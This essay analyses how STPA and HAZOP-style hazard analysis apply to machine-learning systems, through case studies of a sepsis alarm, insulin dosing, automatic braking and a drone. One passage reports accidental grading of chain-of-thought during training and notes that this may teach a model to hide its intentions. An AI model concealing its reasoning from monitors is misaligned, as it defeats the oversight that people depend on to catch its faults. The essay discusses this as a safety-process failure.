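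The timing entry depends on how the two models interact. Suppose the managers write 1,000 paragraphs a week, 20 of which describe real risks, and the sentiment model finds all 20. At a false positive rate of 10%, it also marks 98 harmless paragraphs, so the similarity model has 118 paragraphs and up to 6,903 pairs to compare. At a rate of 1%, it has about 30 paragraphs and at most 435 pairs. Cutting the rate tenfold removes about 94% of the pairs. The reviewers see only the pairs that pass the similarity threshold, so a developer who sets the limit before anyone has chosen that threshold is guessing at the reviewers' workload.

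Crombie and Byrne chose the wrong metric for controlling false negatives, the real risks that the tool misses. They propose a tuning requirement on the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless items that the tool correctly ignores, so it measures false positives again. A tool that tags nothing scores 100% on it. The mistake may do little damage, because they also require a minimum true positive rate, the share of real risks that the tool finds, to deal with the hazard of overlooking an important risk.

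### How many scenarios had no unsafe control action

From the 13 control structures, Crombie and Byrne derived 69 loss scenarios linked to UCAs and 86 that were not linked to any UCA. They divide the 86 as follows:

- 23 in which nobody and nothing executed the control action
- 33 in which the execution was wrong
- 30 that concern the controlled process, which may not respond to a correct action.

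The slides also list subtotals of 39, 19 and 25 for the scenarios linked to UCAs. These add up to 83, not 69, and the slides contain no explanation of the difference.

The 39 scenarios include three for each of the 13 control structures: an inadequate decision rule, an unsafe input from another controller, and a failure of the controller itself. Crombie and Byrne call these types of UCA, but in the handbook they are reasons why a UCA might occur. Listing three scenarios for each of 13 structures gives 39 for any system, so the totals show only that an analyst who stopped after the guide words would have missed many scenarios, not that faults in execution are more common than bad decisions.

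The analysis also produced more than 100 mitigations. Most of their themes, such as peer reviews, staffing and maintenance plans, concern management. Some mitigations are tasks for the sponsor, including assigning independent reviewers. The examples specific to AI are selecting appropriate training data and monitoring the model's input data.

One hundred mitigations is a long list for an internal tool whose results a person reviews anyway. Carrying them all out would make excessive lifetime cost, one of the eight hazards in the analysis, more likely. Crombie and Byrne do not rank the mitigations or report which ones the company adopted. They conclude that the work proved STPA's usefulness for the company's guidelines on AI, but a list of proposals cannot show that the tool became safer.

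### Twenty-one ways for control to fail

Crombie and Byrne list 21 possible "interaction failures" in a control structure. In their list, an "actuator" is whatever carries out a command, such as the part that applies an aircraft's brakes. In machine-learning development, it is usually a program or a person following instructions.

| Numbers in the list | Where the fault lies | Interaction failures |
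|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Control action | The controller does not give it; gives it when it is hazardous; gives it too early, too late or out of order; continues it too long or stops too soon |
| 5–7 | Execution that does not happen | The actuator does not receive the action; the actuator does not execute it; the controlled process does not receive it |
| 8–10 | Execution that goes wrong | The actuator executes the action improperly; the actuator responds inadequately; the action reaches the process improperly, or the actuator acts without a command |
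| 11–13 | Controlled process | It does not execute the action; executes it improperly; responds although it received no action |
| 14–16 | Process model | It ignores or misinterprets feedback; is wrong about the state of the system; is wrong about what the process can do or how other controllers behave |
| 17–18 | Feedback | It does not arrive; it is inadequate |
| 19–21 | Controller | Its decision rule is inadequate; it breaks down; it receives an unsafe command from another controller, possibly an attacker |

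Items 1 to 4 are the guide words. Items 5 to 13 can cause harm even if every command is safe, and items 14 to 21 are reasons a controller might give an unsafe command. Crombie and Byrne kept the handbook's duration column as item 4, so a limit that is too low or too high would belong under item 2.

### Right decisions that go wrong

Suppose a customer's contract forbids the company to use that customer's reports for training. The developer writes a correct rule to exclude them, but the data pipeline, the series of programs that prepares the training data, searches for the customer's name in a column that has since been renamed. It removes nothing and finishes without an error message. The guide words reveal no fault in the developer's decision, because the rule was necessary, correct, on time and strict enough.

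Leveson and Thomas warn that a controller may assume its earlier commands have worked, especially if it has no feedback about them. A count of removed reports would help, but a count of zero could mean either that the removal failed or that the customer sent no reports. A more reliable test is to plant a dummy report from that customer and check that it is removed.

A pipeline can also apply a sensible rule badly. Developers often try to remove test questions from training data, because a model that has already seen them will score better than it should. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) compares ways of doing this. Two of them could follow from the same developer's instruction, but their results were very different. Among 80 sampled training items that resembled test questions, a program that looked for exact matches removed none. When the program removed items with a similarity of at least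 0.80, 88% of the sampled items it removed should have stayed.

Companies that train large language models have had similar accidents. Some try to keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, out of scoring during training, because scoring it may teach the model to hide its intentions. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed this reasoning to scoring in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI had a policy against scoring the reasoning, but reports in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it did so by accident. An earlier case at Anthropic is closer to a UCA, because the company had apparently not made clear whether it wanted to keep the reasoning out of scoring.

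Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the error that affected 8% of episodes. The chance of missing it would be about one in 4,000. But another error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and the same check would miss it at least 99% of the time. A team that wants feedback on whether its pipeline follows a rule therefore has to decide how rare a violation it needs to detect.

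The controlled process may also fail to respond to a command that reaches it intact. In the handbook's example, an aircraft on a wet runway does not slow down although its brakes are on. At the Aerospace Corporation, managers might attend the sponsor's training, understand it and still leave bad news out of their reports because their superiors read them.

A process can even change without a command. The tool uses licensed similarity software. If the supplier released an update that lowered every score by five percentage points, two reports that used to score 68% would score 63%, and the tool would no longer tag them. This would have the same effect as raising the threshold to 70%, although nobody at the company had changed the setting.

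### Reaching these faults with the guide words

Whether a fault counts as a UCA depends partly on how much detail the analyst puts in the control structure. If the control action is "exclude test questions", a similarity threshold of 0.80 is a fault in how that action is carried out, but if "set the similarity threshold" is a separate control action, the same fault is a UCA under "too low". An analyst can also treat the pipeline as a controller that removes reports. "Not providing" then covers the renamed column, because the pipeline does not remove a report when the contract forbids its use. Each extra control action adds four prompts, so adding them is practical only for the most important parts of a pipeline.

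Thomas provides another way to reach these faults in his stricter version of step four. The analyst inverts each UCA, so that the controller now behaves correctly, and looks for ways in which the same harm could still occur. For the customer's reports, the method works like this:

1. Start with the UCA: the developer does not exclude the reports when the contract forbids their use.
2. Invert it: the developer does exclude them.
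3. Look for faults on the way to the process: the pipeline does not receive the rule, perhaps because it is still running last month's version.
4. Look for faults in the process itself: the pipeline receives the rule but leaves the reports in the data, as with the renamed column.

Thomas applies steps 3 and 4 to all four of the handbook's columns, which gives eight more prompts for each control action. The guide words can therefore lead an analyst to execution faults, but only indirectly, through step 4. The two STPA tables for the prescription and face-recognition systems stop at step 3, so they include no systematic search for correct team decisions that the pipeline did not carry out.

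### An infrared image processor

Crombie and Byrne also applied STPA to a conceptual system that looks for faint targets in infrared images to help its users track objects in space. It has one neural network and monitors that check the network's inputs and outputs. They treated the system as an early concept and concentrated on technical faults in its architecture, with less attention to how people would develop it. The analysis was unfinished when they presented it, and they give no counts.

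It found that developers would need tools to analyse the monitors' statistics and the image data. In STPA's terms, the developers lacked usable feedback. Crombie and Byrne also found that software for model-based systems engineering, which stores a design as linked data instead of separate documents, made it easy to maintain the analysis and generate its tables. SERC's *AI4SE 2023 Report* (2025), which summarises their talk at a workshop that September, repeats the recommendation to use such software during concept development.

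The focus on architecture suits a system that nobody has built, but it leaves out decisions that may matter more here than in the text-screening tool. The image processor handles each image independently and delivers the result almost at once, so a person has little time to intervene. Much of the control must come from the monitors, which the developers have to train and tune in advance. An input monitor that is too sensitive may reject an image because it contains something new, which could be the object the user is looking for. If the monitor is too lax, the network will process images unlike any in its training data, and the user will receive the results without a warning.

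## Sepsis alarms and insulin dosing: a guideline for analysts without safety training

Jatho and colleagues had an STPA expert on both of their teams, but most companies that build machine-learning systems probably don't employ one. In *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon tried to make the method usable without such an expert. They applied STPA to three AI systems: the film-maker's storyboarding tool, an alarm for sepsis in premature babies, and a program that doses insulin. They turned what they learned into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a step-by-step guideline for people with no training in system safety.

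Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) introduces Leveson's work to people who work on AI. It applies seven of her lessons to AI and treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its users and institutions. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from the same standpoint.

### Two medical systems and their boundaries

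Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection. In premature babies, its symptoms resemble those of other conditions and laboratory results often come late, so a Dutch team built a model to warn doctors before they suspect it. The doctor makes the final decision. *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* (van den Berg et al., 2023) compared 292 infants who had late-onset sepsis with 1,497 who did not. The model's developers report a logistic regression, which outputs a probability, although Rismani, Dobbe and Moon call it a linear regression.

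The Canadian insulin program is for an artificial pancreas, a device that injects insulin automatically, and no person approves each dose. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a score its developers define.

For the insulin program, the lead author met monthly with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom had developed insulin-dosing algorithms. For the sepsis alarm, the lead author had a preliminary meeting with the developers but relied mainly on their published paper, which is weak evidence of how a team makes decisions.

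In STPA, a system boundary encloses the part of a system that designers, users or programs have some control over. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew three boundaries for each case and a control diagram for each boundary, which gave nine diagrams.

| Boundary | Sepsis alarm | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collecting and processing the data | Developing the algorithm |
| 2 | Developing and evaluating the model | The algorithm sets the doses |
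| 3 | Doctors use the alarm | The patient uses the device |

The insulin case has no boundary for data, perhaps because the algorithm learned from a simulator. In *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023) picked one of 30 virtual patients at random and trained the algorithm on that patient. The choice of simulator and patient matters as much here as the choice of dataset does in other cases, so an analyst should list that choice as a control action.

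For the third sepsis boundary, the analysts had to find out whether the hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm. If it does, the alarm is a control action and the system sits above the doctor in the diagram. Otherwise, the alarm is feedback to the doctor. The software is the same in both cases, but only a control action gets a row in the table of guide words.

The paper also sorts the losses into three kinds. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as the death of an infant or a diabetic patient. Performance-related losses include wasted time and money and damage to the doctor's reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover other harms to people and groups, such as an infant's loss of privacy or a diabetic patient's loss of comfort and autonomy. The categories overlap, since a doctor's reputation is surely a social matter too. The overlap doesn't affect the analysis, because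 STPA treats every loss the same way, and the categories help analysts remember to look beyond physical injury.

### Three kinds of unsafe control action

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found three main kinds of UCA:

- **Malfunction:** the insulin pump cannot release the necessary amount, or the sepsis system raises a wrong alarm.
- **Poor design decision or misuse:** the data team gives the sepsis model variables that reveal a doctor's suspicion.
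- **Failed communication or coordination:** developers receive the wrong safety requirements, or have too little time to meet them before a launch.

Malfunctions were the most common type of entry. This is surprising, because STPA's advocates value it for accidents in which nothing breaks. It may be partly because some of these entries belong in step four, such as a pump that receives a safe command but cannot deliver the dose. Likewise, wrong requirements could lead developers to make an unsafe decision, but the developers have not yet made one.

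The guide words describe how a command can be wrong, while the three kinds mostly describe why something went wrong. The three kinds make poor prompts because an analyst told to "look for poor design decisions" still doesn't know what would make a decision poor. They are more useful once the list is complete, when someone has to decide whether an engineer or a manager should deal with each entry.

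### A model that repeats the doctor's suspicion

The sepsis UCA about variables can occur when the model's inputs include orders for blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. Doctors order this test when they suspect sepsis, so the model can learn that infants with an order often have sepsis. It then raises the alarm after the doctor has already acted.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 infants, 100 of whom had sepsis. By the time of the prediction, doctors had ordered cultures for 80 of those 100 and for 45 of the other 900. A model that only repeats the orders flags 125 infants and misses all 20 cases that no doctor suspected, where an early warning could have helped most. Its results still look impressive, because it finds 80% of the sepsis cases and 64% of the infants it flags have sepsis.

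Developers often summarise such a model with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing at random would achieve 0.5. The invented model achieves 0.875 for all infants but only 0.5 for those whom no doctor suspected of having sepsis.

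Something similar happened with a real model for adults. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals use, on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan.

| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
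| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before doctors ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all the stays, so flagging patients at random would give about the 5% in the last row. Leaked suspicion may not explain the whole fall, because early predictions are also based on less data.

The usual test, shown in the middle row, is not strict enough. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A team that made the mistake could therefore still get a better-than-chance result on the usual test.

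The Dutch developers, Van den Berg and colleagues, knew about this danger, so they left out variables that indicated an existing suspicion and used heart rate and oxygen saturation instead. Their model achieved an AUROC of 0.73 at the moment of suspicion. In a simulation with no more than three alarms a day, it detected at least 47% of the cases before doctors suspected them. The UCA is a good example of a hazard, but it is not evidence that STPA found something the developers had missed. It should stay on the list anyway, so that whoever next adds a variable to the model can check for it.

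### Which guide word reveals the leak

The control action is "select the clinical variables", and the controller is the data processing team. The four guide words give quite different results.

| Guide word | Possible unsafe control action | Does it reveal the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing | The team makes no selection when the software includes every column by default | Only if the analyst checks what the columns contain |
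| Providing | The team selects a variable when its value depends on whether a doctor already suspects sepsis | Yes |
| Wrong timing | The team selects variables before doctors have explained how they record a suspicion | No, though it reveals a likely cause |
| Too low or too high | The team selects too few variables, or too many | No, because one leaking variable is enough |

The guide word "wrong timing" applies to when the team makes its selection, not when a doctor enters an order. This fault therefore doesn't belong under "wrong timing" just because the doctor's order comes before the alarm.

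The common "no time machine rule", which forbids inputs from after the moment of prediction, does not help either. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that developers need more than this rule. If a doctor orders a culture at nine o'clock, a prediction at ten can use the order without breaking the rule.

An analyst could find the leak with "too low" by listing another control action, such as "set how many hours before the diagnosis the input data must end". The context would be that doctors usually order tests earlier than that. But a short gap would not be enough. In Kamran and colleagues' data, the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, and a quarter of orders came more than 11 hours before. Removing the variable is therefore safer than looking for the right gap.

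Inverting the entry under "providing" gives a requirement that can be hard to follow. Suppose the team removes all the orders but keeps the result of a blood test that doctors request only when they suspect an infection. The result is missing for all other infants, so whether the cell is filled reveals as much as the order did. A data team may not know which tests are routine on a particular ward, so the control structure needs feedback from the doctors and nurses who work there.

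### Insulin that is still active

*From Silos to Systems* lists one UCA for the insulin system, in which the pump cannot release enough insulin. An overdose is at least as serious, and Basu and colleagues explain how a dosing program could cause one. Insulin takes time to act and then keeps acting for some time. A program that uses only the current blood glucose reading may give another dose because the reading is still high, and repeat this until the doses add up to too much.

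Their remedy is to give the program a running total of the insulin that is still active:

active insulin now = λ × active insulin at the previous step + the previous dose

Here λ is the share of the earlier effect that remains after one step. If λ is 0.8 and the program gives 2 units at every step, the total is 2 units after the first dose, then 3.6, 4.88 and 5.9, and it approaches 10. A program that counts only its latest dose uses a total of 2 at every step.

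This suggests a UCA for the second boundary and another for the first:

- The algorithm gives more than TBD units when earlier doses are still active.
- The developers do not include active insulin in the algorithm's inputs when a dose acts for longer than one step.

The first UCA is about the size of the dose, which is most of what a dosing program decides. But Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's summary of STPA gives only these examples of UCA types: executing an action, not executing it, and executing it at the wrong time. A trained analyst would know to consider dose size under "providing", but a beginner might not. A guideline for beginners therefore needs a "too low or too high" column more than the handbook does.

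The reward is another setting to examine. Basu and colleagues subtract 100 points and end the trial if glucose falls below 70 or rises above 200. They designed the reward to avoid overdoses, and it also penalises large doses. But very low glucose can make a person lose consciousness quickly, while a reading slightly above 200 is usually less urgent. An analyst could therefore ask whether the penalty for low glucose is too low compared with the one for high glucose. So far the researchers have tested the program only on simulated patients.

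### Why the model makes a poor boundary

Developers choose a model's training data and its architecture (its internal layout). But Rismani, Dobbe and Moon point out that developers do not control what the model learns, and sometimes do not understand it. This limits an analyst's ability to draw a boundary around the model alone, because nobody can adjust what it has learned directly. The three researchers instead draw boundaries around the model together with the people or devices that build it, use it or carry out its commands.

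The safety constraints apply to the model's inputs, its tests and the use of its outputs. For example, engineers could build a limit on active insulin into the pump, and the limit would hold whatever the algorithm had learned.

How much this matters depends on the model. A logistic regression has one weight for each variable, which developers can read, but a large neural network has no comparable list. Van den Berg and colleagues had medical experts review how much each variable contributed to the predictions. Such a review could expose a heavy reliance on blood-culture orders, so the sepsis alarm is a weak example of the problem.

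Learned models share this difficulty with human controllers. An airline cannot set a pilot's beliefs directly, but STPA still treats the pilot as a controller with a process model, which the airline can influence through training and instruments. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon similarly suggest that analysts record changes in what a model has learned as changes in its process model. Other researchers have tried to extend the analysis to training itself.

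### Four pilot readers

Four graduate students from a course on responsible AI tested an early draft of PHASE, and the authors used their feedback to make its language clearer. The authors say the pilot helped them "validate" the guideline. The pilot may well have shown that people could follow the text, but the paper does not report what hazards the students found, how long they took or how their work compared with an expert's. Students on such a course probably also know more about AI's harms than a typical product team does.

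The three case studies cannot show whether PHASE helps analysts without safety training. The lead author carried them out with the handbook before the guideline existed, and the authors' fields include control theory and systems engineering. A better test would give the sepsis project to two groups of untrained developers, one using PHASE and the other using the handbook, and count how many people in each group notice the leaking variables.

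PHASE requires "adequate expertise and time", as its authors acknowledge, which is hard to reconcile with their aim of making it usable without training. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that even someone who already works in system safety needs up to a few weeks to learn STPA. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon warn that a poor analysis can give false assurance. An easier guideline could make false assurance more likely, because more people could complete the tables without knowing what they had missed.

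PHASE does not seem to have been widely adopted. Lead author Shalaleh Rismani's page at Mila, a Montreal AI institute, lists the paper without a journal or conference, and no other group appears to have published an analysis that uses the guideline. Researchers have continued to apply STPA itself to related problems. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, for example, covers doctors who misread diagnostic software or rely on it too much.

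Rismani has since worked on how researchers measure the harms of AI. According to Mila, *Measuring What Matters* reviewed nearly 800 measures and found that most assess the model or its output, while few cover how parts of a system interact. Many also lack guidance on meaningful thresholds, so a team with "TBD" in a requirement may find little help in choosing the number.

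## Automatic braking and reinforcement learning: taking the analysis inside training

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon advised against drawing a boundary around a model alone, because nobody can directly adjust what it has learned. Other researchers have nevertheless extended hazard analysis to the training process, and even to the layers of a neural network. They did this because when a car fails to brake in a test, its developers want to know which part of the training to change, and advice to "choose suitable data" is too general to help them.

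Researchers have published at least three methods for this. DeepSTPA and RL-STPA adapt STPA, while HILLS adapts HAZOP, the chemical industry's older guide-word method.

### A survey of 31 papers

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning parts, then proposes DeepSTPA. Only two of the papers covered how developers build such a system, and most looked only at its operation after deployment.

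*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) also concentrates on operation. They analysed a planned flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with another. Their diagram shows the network as a single controller, and most of the protection comes from outside it. Separate software replaces a dangerous command with the nearest safe one, and a pilot on board can take over.

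DeepSTPA brings development into the analysis by adding control loops for how each stage handles data and by dividing the model into its layers. A layer is a group of simple computing units that receive numbers from the previous layer and pass new numbers on. An analyst can then look for the cause of bad braking in the data, the training or a particular layer. In their own comparison, Qi, Dong and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as slower and more costly than ordinary STPA.

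### From the road back to a training batch

The case study concerns an automatic emergency braking system like the one in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017). The learning program, or agent, receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position. Every tenth of a second, it chooses no, weak, medium or strong braking. It learned in a simulator, where the pedestrian either crossed the road or stayed put.

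Qi, Dong and colleagues list five UCAs for the braking system. The most obvious danger is that the agent does not brake for someone who is crossing, and Chae and colleagues' account of the training makes it possible to trace one cause:

1. On the road, the car comes within three metres of a crossing pedestrian, which the simulator counts as a collision.
2. The agent did not brake when the pedestrian was crossing. This is the UCA.
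3. The agent had not learned that carrying on would lead to a collision.
4. Few of the examples it trained on contained a collision.
5. The developers had set the training program to pick its examples at random from a memory of past time steps, in which collisions were rare.

Only the fifth step is a decision a developer can change. The program picked batches of 32 time steps from a memory of 10,000. If ten of the 10,000 were collisions, about 97% of the batches would contain none. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because it has fewer collisions to learn from.

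Chae and colleagues solved this with a second memory that stored only collisions, and they added ten records from it to every batch. The agent's results then settled after 2,000 simulated encounters, whereas without the second memory they kept fluctuating. In the guide words used here, the fault belongs under "too low":

- UCA: the developers put fewer than TBD collision records in each batch when collisions are rare in the simulator.
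- Requirement: the developers must put at least TBD collision records in each batch when collisions are rare in the simulator.

Chae and colleagues found and fixed the problem six years before DeepSTPA, so the case is not evidence that DeepSTPA discovers such causes. Their comparison of training with and without the second memory is also better evidence than any trace on paper. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes an attempt to work forwards, from a developer's mistake to its effect on safety, and reports that this was intractable in practice because training is so opaque and complex. Working backwards from a hazard gives a team a list of possible causes, but the team still needs an experiment to find out which of them matter.

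"Too low" can also apply to the agent's reward. Chae and colleagues subtract 100 + 0.01v² points for a collision, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The agent loses 102.8 points for a collision at 60 km/h and 100.1 for one at 10 km/h, a difference of less than 3%, although the faster car has 36 times the energy. The speed term is meant to make the agent slow down even when it cannot avoid a collision, so an analyst might well suspect that its weight is too low. The weight was apparently high enough in the simulations, since the agent braked fully in the collisions it could not avoid. The developers would need to repeat that check if they changed the rest of the reward.

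### Dividing a flight instead of a controller

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, April 2026) starts later, with an agent that has already learned a policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Senczyszyn and colleagues argue that such a policy has no separate parts for navigating, avoiding trees and landing, so an analyst cannot draw its internal control structure. They therefore divide the mission rather than the policy.

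| Step in STPA | What RL-STPA does |
|---|---|
| Define the purpose | Keeps the step unchanged |
| Model the control structure | Divides the mission into subtasks and tests the policy on each one |
| Identify UCAs | Applies the guide words to the agent's behaviour during a subtask |
| Identify loss scenarios | Adds wind, sensor noise, delays and other disturbances, then examines the runs that go wrong |
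| Write requirements | Limits where the agent may operate, or changes its reward and training and repeats the analysis |

Testing is divided, but the agent still trains on the whole mission because some useful behaviour may emerge only when it has to balance all its goals.

Testing can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to put in a diagram, which is an advantage with learned systems. *From Silos to Systems* warns that generative models may develop capabilities that amount to new control actions. But RL-STPA has no diagram of the people who set the reward and choose the training conditions, although all its remedies are decisions for those people. Most of its work also requires a trained agent, whereas Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA before the main design decisions, when changes are easier to make.

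### Guide words for a stretch of behaviour

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and deliver within half a metre of its target. The mission has three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results concern obstacle avoidance.

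The drone's agent chooses an action at every time step, and a single bad choice rarely matters. The analysts therefore treat "obstacle avoidance" as the control action, even though the agent never issues a command of that name. They suggest that "unsafe agent action" might be a better term than "unsafe control action" (UCA).

| Column in RL-STPA | Unsafe behaviour | Column in the four guide words used here |
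|---|---|---|
| Not providing | The agent does not avoid an obstacle it is approaching | Not providing |
| Providing | The agent makes an avoiding manoeuvre when there is no obstacle | Providing |
| Too early, too late, out of order | The agent starts to avoid the obstacle too late | Wrong timing |
| Stopped too soon, applied too long | The agent avoids the obstacle with too little force | Too low or too high |

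The last entry is in the wrong column because force is an amount, not a duration. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failed flights to this fault, yet it had no column of its own. They also report that in medium wind the agent used too much force as well as too little, but their table lists only too little. A "too low or too high" column would have prompted entries for both.

The table's duration column covers force instead, so the table contains no duration faults. An example of a duration fault would be a drone turning away from a tree and straightening out before it has passed the next one.

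Late and weak reactions are hard to tell apart from the flight path alone. Suppose one drone starts to move sideways a second before it reaches a tree, accelerating at 1.25 metres per second squared, and another starts half a second before, accelerating at 5. Both have moved about 0.6 metres sideways when they reach the tree. A human pilot who reacts late needs an earlier warning, while one who reacts weakly needs to steer harder. The distinction matters less for the agent, because a penalty for flying too close to trees discourages both faults.

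### What the drone did in the wind

The researchers tested obstacle avoidance with a single tree at five wind speeds, apparently with 20 flights at each.

| Wind, metres per second | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In still air, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three reduced the success rate to 90%.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in its training. This is too generous. One of the 20 flights at that wind speed failed, but a drone that fails one flight in five would still do at least that well in about 7% of 20-flight tests. The drone also came within 0.25 metres of the tree in still air. The researchers count those flights as successes because the drone got past the tree, but flying too close to an obstacle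 is the first hazard on their list, so a hazard occurred within the conditions they approved.

The tests also cover a small part of what the method calls for. The researchers list eight kinds of disturbance, including fog, blocked sensors and slow motors. Five levels of each would give 390,625 combinations, or about 7.8 million flights at 20 per combination. They propose concentrating on the riskiest combinations and acknowledge that rare failures may still escape. They do not compare RL-STPA with an ordinary test programme, which for an outdoor drone would surely include wind.

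### Feeding the hazards back into training

In response to these results, the researchers added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles and training stages at each wind level. Each stage lasts three million time steps, compared with 20 million for the original training. They do not report how the retrained drone performed, citing a lack of space. Using identified hazards to improve training is the most distinctive part of RL-STPA, but the paper provides no evidence yet that it works.

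Both changes are decisions by developers, so an analyst can apply the four guide words to them. Under "providing", one UCA is training the drone at every wind speed in the test when the team has no other test for wind. A good result would then show only that the drone can handle winds it has practised in. The team could keep one speed, such as 7 metres per second, only for testing. Under "too high", too much practice in strong wind might make the drone worse in calm air, so the team should also repeat the calm test.

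The penalty needs similar care. To score the drone's flights in the test, the researchers use this formula:

penalty = −5 × (limit − distance) / limit

With a limit of 0.25 metres, a drone 0.10 metres from a tree loses 3 points, but at one metre the formula gives it 15 points. The researchers presumably apply the formula only inside the limit. A developer who copied it into the reward without that condition would teach the drone to stay far from trees, which might keep it from reaching its target.

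### Words for faulty data

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) present a method called HILLS in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. It has three levels: the whole system, the development of its machine-learning parts, and the inside of the model. They apply it to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-detection network to find its dock.

Development has its own level because an analyst who examines only the vehicle can't see how the images were labelled. Qi, Conmy and colleagues call a fault at the two lower levels a "latent hazard" because an inaccurate model causes no harm until the vehicle acts on its output.

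In HAZOP, analysts apply guide words to the parts of a system, called nodes. At the development level, the nodes include data collection, labelling and the choice of hyperparameters (settings that developers fix before training). The researchers redefined three of HAZOP's words for this level. "Less" and "more" refer to amounts of data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete definition or setting. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

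The example of labelling the vehicle's pictures shows how these guide words compare with the four used here. Two of the faults, wrong labels and pictures that nobody can label, come from the HILLS analysis. The other faults are illustrative examples.

| HILLS guide word | Fault | Where it belongs in STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A labeller marks a rock as the dock | Providing, if the labeller is a controller; otherwise step four |
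| Incapable | The picture shows too little for anyone to label it | Providing: the team demands a label for every picture when some are unreadable |
| Part of | The instructions do not cover a half-hidden dock | Not providing |
| Less | The team orders too few labelled pictures | Too low |
| More | The team orders more pictures than the labellers can check | Too high |
| Perturbed | An attacker changes the labels | Step four |
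| No new or redefined word | The team changes the instructions when half the pictures already have labels | Wrong timing |

"Incapable" is the best of the new words because an analyst who has never worked with data could easily fill in the "providing" column without thinking of unreadable pictures. "Perturbed" also helps prevent an oversight, because STPA considers attackers mainly in step four, which analysts sometimes skip.

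HILLS is weaker on timing. HAZOP's ordinary "early" and "late" are still available, but no deviation in the paper's sample tables uses either word. The HILLS words also describe what is wrong with the data but not who should have acted differently, whereas STPA's entries always name a controller, so somebody is responsible for each requirement.

The word "wrong" has the same defect as "inappropriate" in the earlier analyses. In one HILLS entry, a wrong setting leads to an inappropriate hyperparameter because the user made a mistake with the setting. The user learns nothing from this. A much better entry, about the inside of the model, links faulty image features to a learning rate that is too large, through a problem called "dying ReLU".

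The learning rate determines how far each training update changes the model's parameters. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. Suppose its sum is 0.5x + 0.1, where the input x lies between 0 and 1, and an update subtracts the learning rate times 2 from the 0.1. A rate of 0.01 reduces the 0.1 to 0.08, which does no harm. A rate of 1 reduces it to −1.9, so the sum is negative for every possible input. The unit then always outputs zero and receives no further updates, so training on the same range of inputs can't change this. An analyst who applies "too high" to the action "set the learning rate" immediately identifies the relevant setting, but has to know about ReLUs to see the danger.

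Qi, Conmy and colleagues considered HAZOP easier to conduct and explain than STPA, and left STPA for future work. DeepSTPA, from an overlapping team, followed a year later.

### Whether a layer can be a controller

HAZOP can easily include a layer of a network, because a HAZOP node only needs a function. Including a layer is harder to justify in DeepSTPA, because STPA applies its guide words to the commands of a controller. The *STPA Handbook* associates controllers with purposeful decisions and supervision, and a layer has neither. It does arithmetic on the numbers it receives, does not monitor the next layer, and has no goal that it could pursue by other means. Qi, Dong and colleagues treat layers as controllers but do not address this objection.

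Leveson's account of controls partly supports treating a network's layers as controls. She writes that controls need not involve a human or automated controller, and gives the example of the O-rings on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which were meant to control hot gas by sealing a gap. A layer could control what passes through a network in the same loose sense. But an O-ring issues no commands, so an analyst cannot consider whether it issued one too late. Her account therefore justifies including layers somewhere in the analysis, but not giving them a row in the table of guide words.

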